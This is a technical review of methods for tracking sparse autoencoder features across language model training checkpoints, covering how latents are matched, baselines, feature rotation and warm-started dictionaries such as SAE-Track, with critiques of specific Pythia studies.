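The forum post *Tentatively found 600 monosemantic features in a small LM* had already compared separately trained dictionaries on Pythia-70M, but to check whether features were real. It treats a high cosine similarity between latents in two dictionaries as a sign of a real feature, on the reasoning that both dictionaries are unlikely to make the same mistake. One latent had a counterpart with a similarity of about 0.99. This inference is reasonable when similarity is high, but tracking feature births and deaths also requires interpreting low similarity, which is weak evidence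 that the model has changed.

### From dictionaries to lineages

The usual procedure starts by training one SAE per checkpoint, all with the same number of latents, sparsity and training text. Each SAE should have a different seed, as in the no-change baseline, because shared starting weights can inflate the match rate. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that it had used the same seed for every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection. They suspect that another group's success in matching latents between adjacent layers of Gemma 2 depended on the shared seed.

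The researcher then removes the dead latents and scales every remaining decoder direction to length one. If the dead latents were kept, they would add to the apparent births and deaths when the seeds differ, and many would match almost perfectly when the seed is shared, even though they had learned nothing.

With the scaled directions as the columns of two matrices, $D$ for the earlier checkpoint and $D'$ for the later one, a single multiplication gives every cosine similarity at once:

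$$S = D^\top D', \qquad S_{ij} = d_i \cdot d'_j$$

For two dictionaries of 32,768 latents, *S* has more than a billion entries and takes up about 4.3 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. The researcher chooses pairs of latents from this matrix, discards those whose entries fall below a threshold, and repeats the process for the next pair of checkpoints. Linking the remaining pairs across checkpoints produces the lineages. An unmatched latent is an apparent death if it is in the earlier dictionary and an apparent birth if it is in the later one.

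The threshold is necessary because every latent has a nearest neighbour, even if it has no counterpart. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* compares GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents. Both dictionaries have a latent for the word "with", and the similarity between the two is 0.99. The larger dictionary also has a latent for "make sure". Its nearest neighbour in the smaller one responds to words such as "suggest" and "note", with a similarity of 0.35. The next two nearest respond to "surely" and to "protect", with similarities of about 0.30. All three neighbours are more similar to the "make sure" latent than expected by chance and are loosely related to it in meaning, but none is the same feature.

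The choice of threshold can decide the result. In a forum comment, Eoin Farrell compared two dictionaries of 24,576 latents, one trained with an L1 penalty and the other with a different penalty. He found matches for 10% of the latents at a threshold of 0.9, 32% at 0.8, and 50% at 0.686. If the dictionaries had come from two checkpoints, 90% or 50% of the latents could have appeared to die, depending on the threshold.

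### Three ways to choose the pairs

Suppose an earlier dictionary has latents A, B and C, a later one has X, Y and Z, and the threshold is 0.7. These are their cosine similarities, with invented figures:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| **B** | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| **C** | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

Nearest-neighbour matching gives each earlier latent its most similar later one, even if another latent has already taken it. Mutual-nearest matching keeps a pair only if each latent is the other's nearest neighbour. The Hungarian algorithm picks the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. The same matrix gives a different history under each rule:

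| Rule | Matches | Apparent deaths | Apparent births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | A–X, B–X, C–Y | none | Z |
| Mutual nearest | A–X | B, C | Y, Z |
| Hungarian | A–Y, B–X | C | Z |

Nearest-neighbour matching from the earlier dictionary to the later one finds no deaths, because A and B can both match X. This might be correct if A and B have merged. But the result depends on the direction of the search. Starting from the later dictionary, X and Y both match A, Z has no match above the threshold, and B and C appear to have died.

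Mutual-nearest matching rejects C–Y because Y is slightly closer to A than to C, even though A is closer to X than to Y. It is the most conservative of these rules and gives the highest counts of births and deaths.

The Hungarian algorithm maximizes total similarity, even if that means leaving out the best single pair, A–X. Here it chooses A–Y, B–X and C–Z, which add up to 2.05, over A–X, B–Z and C–Y, which add up to 1.85. The difference comes entirely from C–Z and B–Z, which are both too weak to pass the threshold. If the researcher sets every similarity below 0.7 to zero before running the algorithm, the two arrangements tie at 1.65, and whether B or C is counted as having "died" is arbitrary.

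If a one-to-one rule finds *m* matches between two dictionaries that each have *n* live latents, there are *n* − *m* apparent deaths and *n* − *m* apparent births. The count would therefore show no net growth even if the model had gained thousands of features without losing any.

This matrix is designed to show how the rules differ, but the choice of rule mattered little for Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries. Those dictionaries came from one frozen model, and more features may split or merge in a model that is still training.

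### Errors over many checkpoints

Small error rates become serious when lineages are long. If the procedure finds a feature's true continuation with probability *p* at each transition, and the errors are independent, the chance that its lineage survives *T* transitions is $p^T$. A series of 32 checkpoints, as in *Learning to Read Out*, has 31 transitions. With *p* at 95%,

$$0.95^{31} \approx 0.20$$

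so only about a fifth of the lineages would reach the end, even if every feature had lasted throughout. Keeping 90% of them intact would require the procedure to find 99.7% of the continuations at each transition.

The missed matches also create many false births and deaths. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents, a 5% miss rate breaks about 1,600 lineages at every transition, and each break counts as one death and one birth. Over the whole series, the study would report some 50,000 deaths and as many births, even though no features had appeared or disappeared in the model.

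A wrong match lets a lineage continue after it has switched to another feature. If 2% of links are wrong, nearly half of the lineages that cross 31 transitions contain at least one wrong link. A chain can also drift without any single obvious error, because two links that only just pass a threshold of 0.7 can connect directions at right angles to each other.

Researchers can compare the first and last features in a lineage directly to check whether it has drifted from its starting feature. When a feature has no match at the next checkpoint, they can also search the one after that, in case a single dictionary missed a feature that the dictionaries before and after it contain. This repairs some broken lineages but creates more opportunities for false matches.

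### Features that rotate

Matching by direction assumes that a feature keeps its direction, but the model may start to represent the same property along a different one. If a feature rotates by 60 degrees between two checkpoints, the cosine similarity between its old and new directions is 0.5. With a matching threshold of 0.7, this one feature would be counted as two, one that disappeared and one that newly formed.

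Xu and colleagues found that feature directions in real models keep drifting after the features have acquired a recognisable meaning, and settle fully only late in training. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), which uses crosscoders, also reports features that rotate. Apparent feature turnover is therefore especially suspect in the early and middle parts of training.

Using more checkpoints makes gradual rotation easier to follow. If a 60-degree rotation is spread evenly over six transitions, each step is only 10 degrees, and the similarity between neighbouring checkpoints stays above 0.98. But the matching procedure can lose the feature at any of the six transitions, and at a 5% miss rate per transition, 26% of the lineages would break. The best spacing depends on how fast the features rotate and how reproducible the dictionaries are. Researchers can measure reproducibility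 on a frozen checkpoint before choosing the spacing.

### The text used to train the SAE

The text used to train the SAEs also affects how many latents match. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in their seeds, then repeated the experiment with different text. They paired decoder directions with the Hungarian algorithm and used a threshold of 0.7.

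They suspected that SAEs become less reproducible when the text is unfamiliar to the model. To get familiar text, they had each model generate its own, starting from nothing but the marker that opens a document. For unfamiliar text, they used three collections of instructions and answers, which the Pythia models had not been trained to follow. These are the shares of latents that matched:

| SAE training text | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
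|---|---|---|
| Generated by the model itself | 71.5% | 29.1% |
| Alpaca (instructions) | 71.4% | 22.3% |
| Open-Instruct (instructions) | 71.3% | 22.1% |
| FLAN (instructions) | 61.1% | 12.8% |

Switching from self-generated text to FLAN cut the share by more than half in the larger model, but two of the three instruction collections made no difference in the smaller one.

The share fell from 29% to 23% even when Cho and colleagues trained the SAEs for Pythia-2.8B on text generated by Pythia-1.4B, a smaller model from the same family. This matters for any study that uses text generated by each checkpoint, because the text would change along with the model, and an untrained checkpoint would produce little more than random tokens.

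The familiarity explanation has weaker support than the effect itself. Cho and colleagues also trained SAEs on two collections of ordinary web text for five models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B. For four of the five models, SAEs trained on either collection matched better than those trained on the model's own text. The researchers suggest that web text is varied enough to cover what these models have learned. Each share comes from only two seeds, so differences of a percentage point or two may be noise.

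Both SAEs in each pair used the same text, so these figures are no-change baselines, and they show that the baseline varies with the text. If a researcher trained one checkpoint's SAE on web text and the next one's on instructions, the switch would probably add mismatches. Using identical text throughout avoids that problem, but it doesn't make the text equally familiar to every checkpoint, so the baseline could still differ between early and late training.

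### Similar directions, different effects

Two latents can point the same way but activate on different inputs, so removing them may have different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested how often this happens in frozen vision models, which turn images into vectors.

Li trained five SAEs with different seeds in each of three settings and paired their latents with the Hungarian algorithm. The test was to remove one latent's contribution at one layer, run the rest of the model and record the change in its output, δ. Li then did the same with the latent's match in another SAE, which gave a second change, δ′, and compared the two over many images:

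$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

A pair passes if this error is at most 0.25. For instance, if removing the match changes the output in the same direction but half as much, the error is 0.25 and the pair just passes. The last column below covers only strong matches, where both the encoder and decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7.

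| Model and layer | Latents per SAE | All matched pairs that pass | Strong matches that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 89% |

Every pair that passed the test in these settings was a strong match. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents, or replaced the second SAE with one whose decoder directions stayed random. The usual threshold therefore removes pairs that have nothing in common, but 11% to 41% of the pairs that clear it still fail the test.

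The reason is visible in the error at the edited layer, before the rest of the model runs. It depends on the decoder cosine *c*, on how closely the two latents' activations agree across the image (a cosine ρ), and on the ratio *r* of their overall strengths:

$$\epsilon_{\text{layer}} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

With identical activations, ρ and *r* are both 1, and a decoder cosine of 0.7 gives an error of 0.6. Adjusting *r* can reduce the error to $1 - (c\rho)^2$ at best, so an error of 0.25 or less requires a decoder cosine of at least 0.87, even if the activations agree perfectly. This layer error predicted the outcome of the full test for about 99% of pairs. Li found one exception that persisted, a pair with an error of 0.18 at the layer and 0.45 at the output, so later layers can enlarge a small difference.

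Splitting doesn't explain the failures. For each latent, Li also fitted a weighted sum of all the latents in the second SAE and removed that sum instead. Among the hundreds or thousands of weak matches in each setting, at most 11 passed with this sum. If a latent's role had been divided among several others with the same total effect, many more should have passed.

The successes were concentrated in the same latents. At layer 11 of DINOv2, 70% of pairs passed, and 58% of latents passed with all four other SAEs. If success had been independent across SAEs, only about 24% of latents would have done so. The formula for surviving lineages also assumes independence, so it may underestimate how often real lineages survive.

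Li's SAEs used an L1 penalty and had between 76 and 552 active latents per token, far more than most language-model SAEs, so the percentages may not carry over. If the test were applied across checkpoints, two latents that make the same contribution to the activations could also have different effects, because the later layers change during training and can learn to use that contribution differently.

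### Comparing populations instead

Some questions about training don't require matching individual latents. In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) studied a 1.8-billion-parameter language model trained mostly on English and Japanese. They trained a separate TopK SAE at each of six checkpoints, from step 10 to step 988,240, and compared the kinds of latents in each dictionary.

The researchers collected up to 50 texts that most activated each latent. They labelled the latent English or Japanese if at least 90% of the text was in that language, and mixed otherwise. Most latents were mixed early on. The share of single-language latents rose towards the middle of training, and mixed ones became more common again later. The researchers also sorted 100 latents per checkpoint by hand. Latents for specific tokens became more common first, followed by latents for concepts, while the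 number of uninterpretable latents fell steadily. This supports Inglis's conclusion about simple and complex features without relying on matching latents between checkpoints.

The word "mixed" covers two very different cases here. The early mixed latents responded to seemingly random fragments, while the late ones responded to related meanings in both languages. In a follow-up, Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, separated the two with a score for each latent:

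$$R = 1 - \frac{H_{\text{semantic}}}{H_{\text{token}}}$$

$H_{\text{token}}$ is the entropy, a measure of variety, of the tokens that activate the latent. $H_{\text{semantic}}$ is the entropy after grouping tokens with similar meanings. Suppose 50% of a latent's activations are on "dog", 40% on "cat" and 10% on "hat". Grouping "dog" with "cat" removes most of the entropy, and the score is about 0.66. A latent that activates on many unrelated tokens scores close to zero.

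The follow-up covered every layer of five models, the largest with 3.7 billion parameters. In a middle layer of that model, the share of mixed latents fell and the score rose between roughly 400 million and 4 billion training tokens. Mixed latents then increased again while the score stayed high, as one would expect if the model was now connecting words across the two languages. Inaba and colleagues also inserted the bilingual part of the finished model's activations into a half-trained version, which improved that version's performance, so the category corresponds to something the model can use.

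Proportions like these depend less on the seed, since two dictionaries could share few individual latents and still contain the same mixture of kinds. The dictionary can still affect them, however. Inaba and colleagues note that the number of latents affects how finely an SAE divides concepts, so a dictionary of fixed size may suit some checkpoints better than others. The hand-sorted samples are also small. With 100 latents, a share near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points. Training a second SAE at each checkpoint would show how much the proportions vary when the model is unchanged, without any matching.

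The proportions can't be used to trace how individual latents developed. For example, one latent from a late checkpoint responds to both "assign" and its Japanese equivalent. It might have come from an English latent that broadened, from two latents that merged, or from neither, and the proportions would be the same in each case.

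## Separate dictionaries matched by activation pattern

Researchers can also follow a latent by the tokens that activate it. This can match a feature's latents even if its direction has changed between checkpoints, as long as the model still uses the feature for the same text. Stecher and colleagues matched latents this way in two Pythia models. They concluded that about 50 long-lived features, most of them present within the first 1% of training, form a framework around which the rest develop.

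### Correlating activations

To compare latent *u* at one checkpoint with latent *v* at a later one, a researcher runs the same text through both versions of the model and records each latent's activation on every token *s*. The similarity score is the Pearson correlation of the two lists:

$$r(u,v) = \frac{\sum_s \left(a_u(s)-\bar a_u\right)\left(a_v(s)-\bar a_v\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_s \left(a_u(s)-\bar a_u\right)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_s \left(a_v(s)-\bar a_v\right)^2}}$$

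The bars denote averages over the sample. The score is 1 when the two activations rise and fall together in proportion, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Stecher and colleagues computed it on 20,000 token positions from text the models had not seen in training. They chose pairs with the Hungarian algorithm and accepted a match if the correlation was at least 0.5.

This threshold is fairly lenient. If two latents are each active on 100 of the 20,000 tokens, always at the same strength, they reach 0.5 when they share just over half of those tokens.

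A lenient threshold helps when latents split. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) show that when several latents share the original's direction and divide its tokens among them, each part's similarity to the original is the square root of its share of the original's squared activations. (They don't subtract mean activations, which makes little difference for rarely active latents.) After a 60–40 split, the similarities are 0.77 and 0.63, so either part could continue the lineage. One-to-one matching accepts only one of them and counts the other as a birth.

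Suvorikova and colleagues also prove that activation similarity and decoder similarity can vary independently. The two parts of a split latent point in exactly the same direction but are never active together. Conversely, two properties may always occur together in a sample, such as a text being in Korean and using the Korean alphabet. Latents for these properties would have the same activations even if their directions were at right angles. Matching by activation can therefore pair two different features if no text in the sample has one property without the other.

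### Seven checkpoints, four layers

Stecher and colleagues used the checkpoints at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They trained an independent TopK SAE for each checkpoint and layer, using layers 2, 5, 8 and 11 of Pythia-160M and layers 4, 11, 17 and 23 of Pythia-410M, which makes 28 SAEs per model.

They call a live latent stable if it has an accepted match at the next checkpoint. They count a live latent without a match as having died if it is in the earlier dictionary and as born if it is in the later one, regardless of why it has no match.

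Their study covers only the most frequently active latents, because they count a latent as alive only if it is active on at least 0.5% of tokens. With 32 of 49,152 latents active per token, the average latent is active on 0.065% of tokens. At the final checkpoint, 2,408 latents across the four Pythia-160M dictionaries met the threshold, or about 1% of the total. These are probably easier to match than the rest, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that frequently active latents reappear more reliably across seeds.

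### Births in the first 1,000 steps

According to Stecher and colleagues, the birth rate per training step fell about 40-fold in the first 1% of training, which ends at about step 1,000, and about 10-fold more over the rest. They count births by token, so a newborn latent adds one event for every sample token on which it is active. The table gives their totals for the four layers together, and the rates that follow from them:

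| Steps | Transitions | Pythia-160M, birth events | Per step | Pythia-410M, birth events | Per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | 1 | 1,288,000 | 1,288 | 1,414,000 | 1,414 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 | 154,000 | 17 | 287,000 | 32 |
| 10,000 to 143,000 | 4 | 91,000 | 0.7 | 82,000 | 0.6 |

From the first period to the second, the rate fell about 75-fold in the smaller model and 44-fold in the larger one. The data can show only a difference between the first 1% of training and later periods, not a fall within that first 1%, because there is no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000.

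The 40-fold fall is not a reliable estimate of how much faster features form in the first period, because part of it would appear even if the model had not changed. The dictionaries were trained separately, so every transition adds some mismatches, however many steps it covers. If each transition produced the same number of false births, dividing by its length would make the rate nine times higher in the first period than in the second. The first transition also starts from an untrained model, where few latents are likely to match. The measured fall is still much larger than ninefold, and it would be surprising if a model didn't change fastest at the start.

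Counting by token also overstates births relative to deaths. In the first period, Pythia-160M had almost six times as many birth events as death events. Yet its live latents fell from 3,327 to 3,198, so under one-to-one matching, 129 more latents died than were born. The newborn latents presumably had more events because they were active on more tokens.

### Removing the persistent latents

Stecher and colleagues call a lineage persistent if it is stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 persistent latents in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M. Of these, 37 in the smaller model and 29 in the larger already existed by step 1,000. The smaller model still predicted text poorly at that step, with a cross-entropy loss above 5 nats, compared with about 2.9 at the end of training.

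Another of their results implies that many more than 51 latents lasted. They ranked the live latents at step 1,000 by how widely their activations were spread over the sample. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the top quarter survived to the final checkpoint, compared with 0.6% of the bottom quarter. A quarter of the 3,198 live latents is about 800, so more than 340 lineages from the top quarter alone lasted from step 1,000 to the end. All of them would meet the stated definition of persistence, so the 51 must also satisfy some further condition.

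That condition may be breadth, because an appendix describes the persistent latents as "root-level". Roots are latents whose activations cover those of at least ten narrower latents, while leaves cover none. Stecher and colleagues tested the persistent latents by removing all of them at once from all four layers. They measured how far the loss rose above its level when the model runs on complete SAE reconstructions. For comparison, they removed similar numbers of roots that had lasted for fewer checkpoints, and of leaves that were active about as often. These are the increases in nats, with 95% confidence intervals:

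| Latents removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Shorter-lived roots | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In the larger model, removing the persistent latents clearly did the most damage. In the smaller one, the intervals for persistent latents and shorter-lived roots overlap considerably. Removing the leaves was meant to provide a baseline near zero, but in Pythia-410M it did more damage than removing the shorter-lived roots.

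The extra harm from removing persistent latents could reflect their tendency to reappear across dictionaries rather than their long history in the model. Gerasimov and colleagues found that even in a frozen GPT-2, latents that reappear across seeds matter more. A persistent latent has by definition reappeared in several separately trained dictionaries, so removing it would probably have done more harm even if all the dictionaries had come from one checkpoint.

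The increase in loss also came mostly from a minority of the persistent latents. A language model had labelled each latent from its most activating tokens and rated its confidence in the label. In Pythia-160M, removing the 19 latents with low-confidence labels raised the loss by 0.91 nats (0.06 to 2.55). Removing the other 32, which include the recognisable grammar and discourse latents, raised it by only 0.001 (−0.31 to 0.17). Many of the 19 respond to fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text, or to the replacement characters that stand in for unreadable bytes.

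A latent for replacement characters only has to detect the current token, which is possible even in an untrained model because every token has its own starting vector. Its activation pattern will look the same at every checkpoint because the sample text is the same. Stecher and colleagues report that about a third of the persistent latents were already weakly active at step 0. They interpret this as structure that training later amplifies, but some of these latents may only be detecting which token is present.

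### Activation patterns settle before directions

For each persistent latent, Stecher and colleagues compared the activations and the decoder direction at every checkpoint with those at the end of training. At step 1,000, the activations already correlated strongly with the final ones, but the directions had almost no similarity to the final directions and approached them gradually over the rest of training.

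If this is right, many early latents change direction too much to pass a cosine threshold, so matching by direction misses real continuations and makes the features appear to form later than they did.

The researchers also replaced the decoder direction of each persistent latent in the final dictionary with its direction from step 1,000. The loss rose by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, slightly more than when they removed the latents. Restoring the step-1,000 encoder rows instead raised the loss by 0.58 and 0.44 nats. They conclude that training determines early on what these features respond to, then adjusts their directions.

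The method favours this conclusion in two ways. First, the researchers chose latents whose activations correlated from one checkpoint to the next, without requiring their decoder directions to agree. Some of the difference in stability therefore comes from the selection. Choosing lineages by decoder direction and then checking their activations would show how much.

Separately trained dictionaries also have different directions even when the model is frozen. In *Feature Lottery?*, Yang (2026) trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on layer 6 of Pythia-160M and compared its decoder directions before and after training. After matching, their cosine similarity was 0.895, although the activation patterns had changed a great deal. The directions had stayed close to their random starting values, as Korznikov and colleagues also observed in other models. Yang partly attributes the high score to chance,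 arguing that two large sets of random directions pair up almost perfectly, but with 2,048 latents in 768 dimensions, the best match expected by chance has a cosine of only about 0.14.

Latents in two SAEs trained from different random seeds can activate on similar tokens even when their decoder directions differ. Suvorikova and colleagues measured this on a frozen one-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They trained five TopK SAEs, each with 64 latents, from different seeds. Only 1% of latents had a counterpart in another SAE with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7, while about 30% had a counterpart with an activation similarity of at least 0.7. The activation measure somewhat inflates scores for frequently active latents, but the gap is large, and it appeared without any change in the model.

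The test with old decoder directions has the same weakness. If a direction from step 1,000 partly reflects another SAE's random initialization, inserting it would worsen the reconstruction even if the model had not rotated the feature.

Every dictionary was trained independently, so random starts don't easily explain why the directions approached their final values gradually. Xu and colleagues also found late drift with warm-started SAEs. The order that Stecher and colleagues describe is therefore probably real, though their figures may exaggerate it. Directions have the furthest to move early in training, so activation patterns are the safer basis for matching then.

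The early patterns also helped predict which latents would persist. A classifier that used six properties of the activations at step 1,000 ranked a latent that later persisted above one that did not about 80% of the time. But persistent latents are rare, so only four of the 37 latents that the classifier rated highest persisted. Random choice would have found fewer than one.

### The collapse at layer 11

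Stecher and colleagues report that the number of live latents at layer 11 of Pythia-160M fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000, though elsewhere they give the starting figure as about 426. The other three layers they studied changed much less. Taken at face value, these counts mean that more than 90% of layer 11's frequently active features died within 40,000 steps.

Stecher and colleagues report that the model's validation loss kept improving throughout, so only their analysis of individual layers revealed the event. Earlier evidence casts doubt on this. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found that the loss of Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters rises late in training, even on text from the Pile. The final checkpoint of Pythia-160M is also worse than its best one on every benchmark they report. On LAMBADA, which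 tests prediction of a passage's last word, the final checkpoint's accuracy was 38.0% and the best one's was 40.3%.

Measurements made without an SAE confirm that the model itself changed. At layer 11, the average length of the activation vectors rose from 62 to 99 between the two checkpoints, while it fell at the other three layers. The largest single activation value dropped from 108 to 15. The effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions the variation is spread over, fell from 84 to 28, and then to 13 by the end of training.

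Godey and colleagues found a related change in the last layer of the small Pythia models. Around the point where performance declines, the activation vectors for different tokens abruptly start to point in similar directions. They attribute both the decline and this alignment to the models having to predict a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens from a small number of dimensions. Only Pythia models with 160 million parameters or fewer seem to have this problem in the last layer. This fits Stecher and colleagues' comparison with layer 23 of Pythia-410M, also a last layer, where about 580 latents remained active.

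The collapse is therefore not just an effect of retraining the dictionary. But the dictionary no longer reliably shows which features remain, because it fails to reconstruct the layer's activations. Stecher and colleagues score a reconstruction by how well the model predicts text when it uses the reconstructed activations. A score of 1 matches the original model, and 0 matches replacing the activations with their average. The SAE for layer 11 scored −0.33, which is worse than using the average.

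As a control, they trained another SAE for this layer on what they describe as ten times as much data. It had 38 live latents instead of 37, and the score rose only to 0.01. They conclude that the cause is the layer's activations, not undertraining. But most of the extra data went into larger batches, and the number of training steps rose only from 4,000 to 5,000.

The number of steps may matter here. Adam, the optimizer they used, changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step. At their learning rate of 0.0003, a weight can move by about 1.2 in 4,000 steps and 1.5 in 5,000. By the end of training, the typical size of a single activation value at layer 11 was about 3.9. If most of this is an offset common to all tokens, and the researchers didn't rescale the activations first, an SAE bias that starts at zero can't grow enough to match it, so the latents would have to represent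 the offset instead. A longer run with the average activation subtracted beforehand would test this explanation.

The surviving latents are consistent with this explanation. Stecher and colleagues describe about 37 latents that are active on every token, which can't be exactly true because a TopK SAE with *k* = 32 allows only 32 at once. But if these latents take up nearly all 32 places on each token, almost none are left for latents that respond to particular words or topics. Hundreds of latents could then stop activating even if the model still represented their features.

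At least some of the information must have survived, because layer 11 is the last layer and the model computes its predictions from that layer's output. The model could still predict text, but the SAE's reconstruction led to worse predictions than a constant vector did. The SAE therefore failed to capture the part of the activations that the model needed for prediction. This is consistent with a low effective rank, which measures where most of the variation lies, because a direction with little variation can still matter for prediction. Reconstructing such a direction does little to reduce the squared error that the SAE is trained to minimize.

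*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar failure on the last layer of Pythia-70M, where none of the several types of SAE it covers preserved the model's behaviour. The paper treats this as a limitation of SAEs at late layers. For Pythia-160M, the evidence supports a large change in how the last layer represents information, but it doesn't show that any particular one of the 573 missing latents corresponds to a feature the model lost.

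The failed reconstruction may also affect the ablation results for Pythia-160M, because the baseline for those results is a model that already runs on SAE reconstructions at four layers, including layer 11. This could be one reason their confidence intervals are so much wider than those for Pythia-410M.

### The missing baseline

Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with three more seeds for Pythia-160M and two more for Pythia-410M. The number of persistent latents varied by no more than 12%. In Pythia-410M, removing persistent latents always hurt performance more than removing shorter-lived roots.

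These results show that the procedure produces similar statistics each time, but not that it finds the same latents. Two seeds could each give 51 persistent latents with none in common. Matching the persistent latents from one seed with those from another on the same 20,000 tokens would show how many they share.

Stecher and colleagues also don't report a match rate between two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint, so they have no baseline for how many feature births and deaths would appear even if the model hadn't changed.

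Baselines from other models vary widely. In the small story model, Suvorikova and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.48 between latents paired by the Hungarian algorithm. This is just below the threshold of 0.5, so many pairs would probably fail to match even though the model had not changed. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) compared two fully trained SAEs for the same Qwen3 model and found a correlation of 0.77 when each latent was paired with its best counterpart, and 0.87 among mutual best pairs. At these correlations, most latents would match easily.

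The training budget makes the lower figure seem more relevant. The methods section describes 4,000 steps with 64 activation vectors each, which is 256,000 tokens per SAE, but an appendix gives the standard budget as 128,000. If 256,000 is correct, the layer-11 control used five times the usual data instead of ten. Either budget is tiny for 49,152 latents, because each would be active only about 80 to 170 times on average during training. Suvorikova and colleagues used about two million tokens for 64 latents. Ghosh and colleagues' smallest budget, 5 million tokens, was 20 to 40 times larger than the 128,000 or 256,000 tokens used here, and it still gave poor agreement with a well-trained dictionary. Brzozowski and Chung used 50 million tokens for their main experiments with *Aligned Training*.

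The birth counts seem to offer indirect evidence that matching worked well, but they may leave out many latents that had no match. Every live latent is active on at least 100 of the 20,000 sample tokens, so the 91,000 birth events in Pythia-160M after step 10,000 can represent at most 910 births. That is about 8% of the live latents at each of the last four checkpoints, and if the counts are complete, mismatches from retraining must fit within this share. But then at least 1,498 of the 2,408 latents alive at the end would have unbroken lineages going back to step 10,000, which is hard to reconcile with only 51 persistent latents, even if those also had to be roots. If the counts do leave out unmatched latents, they put no limit on the baseline mismatch rate.

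Training a second SAE for every checkpoint and layer, then running the same matching procedure on each pair, would directly measure a baseline for every layer and stage of training, including the untrained model at step 0. Each SAE needs so few tokens that doubling the number of SAEs would take little extra compute.

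## Each dictionary started from the previous one: SAE-Track

SAE-Track (Xu et al., December 2024, revised June 2025) avoids the matching problem by using warm starts. It trains only the first dictionary from scratch and starts each later one as a copy of the previous one, so every latent keeps its index. However, this copying may also make neighbouring dictionaries resemble each other even where the model has changed.

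### The chain of dictionaries

The main example is the residual stream entering layer 4 of Pythia-410M. The first SAE starts from random weights and learns from the untrained model at step 0. Every later SAE inherits all the encoder and decoder weights and trains briefly on activations from its own checkpoint, with an L1 penalty. This is the schedule, including the final checkpoint:

| Model training steps | Number of SAEs | Tokens for each SAE |
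|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 million |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 4 | 5 million |
| 16 to 512, doubling each time | 6 | 15 million |
| 1,000 to 22,000, every 1,000 | 22 | 15 million |
| 23,000 to 143,000, every 5,000 | 25 | 15 million |

Training the 58 SAEs takes about 1.1 billion tokens in total, compared with 17.4 billion if each were trained on 300 million. Training each SAE requires only the current checkpoint and the previous SAE, so researchers could also run the method while the model is still training.

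Xu and colleagues space the later checkpoints more widely because they expect features to change more slowly by then. From step 23,000 on, the model trains on about 10 billion tokens between one SAE and the next, and each SAE trains on 15 million tokens to adapt to the updated model.

More than a quarter of the training budget goes to the first SAE, which is trained on a network with random weights. The other 57 SAEs all derive from it. Gerasimov and colleagues found that most SAE latents in an untrained GPT-2 were unstable, so another seed might well have produced a very different first dictionary.

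### One step or a thousand

The case for a warm start is that the model changes gradually, so a dictionary that fits one checkpoint should nearly fit the next. Xu and colleagues support this with a continuity theorem. Let η be the model's learning rate and *G* the largest possible length of the gradient. One step of gradient descent then moves the weights by at most η*G*. Suppose also that moving the weights by some distance moves an activation vector by at most *L* times that distance (the Lipschitz condition). Then

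$$\lVert x_t - x_{t-1} \rVert \le \eta L G$$

so a learning rate below ε/(*LG*) keeps the change in any activation below ε.

The theorem covers one training step, but in the schedule above only the first two transitions, from step 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, are that short. Over *n* steps, the changes can add up:

$$\lVert x_{t+n} - x_t \rVert \le n\,\eta L G$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that activation vectors have a length of 10 and that one training step can move them by at most 0.01. After 1,000 steps, the bound on the total change is 10, the vector's full length. After 5,000 steps it is 50, which would allow the vector to point in any direction. The real change is probably much smaller, because steps in different directions partly cancel. If the directions were random, 1,000 steps would move a vector only about 32 times as far as one step. But the theorem doesn't prove that steps cancel,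 so this smaller estimate rests on an assumption about training.

The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, while the Pythia models were trained with Adam, which rescales the gradient for each weight. A similar bound would hold with Adam's largest step in place of η*G* and would grow with the gap in the same way.

Even if the activations change only slightly, a latent might not keep its meaning, because many different dictionaries fit the same activations about equally well and the theorem doesn't determine which one training will reach. Xu and colleagues present the theorem as motivation. They acknowledge that real training may not meet its assumptions and that widely spaced checkpoints make tracking harder.

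### What an index identifies

SAE-Track identifies latents by index alone, so every latent survives all 57 transitions by definition. If the dictionaries were trained separately and their latents had to be matched, even a small miss rate at each transition would lose track of most latents by the end. In SAE-Track, any feature births and deaths can appear only as changes in what a numbered latent responds to.

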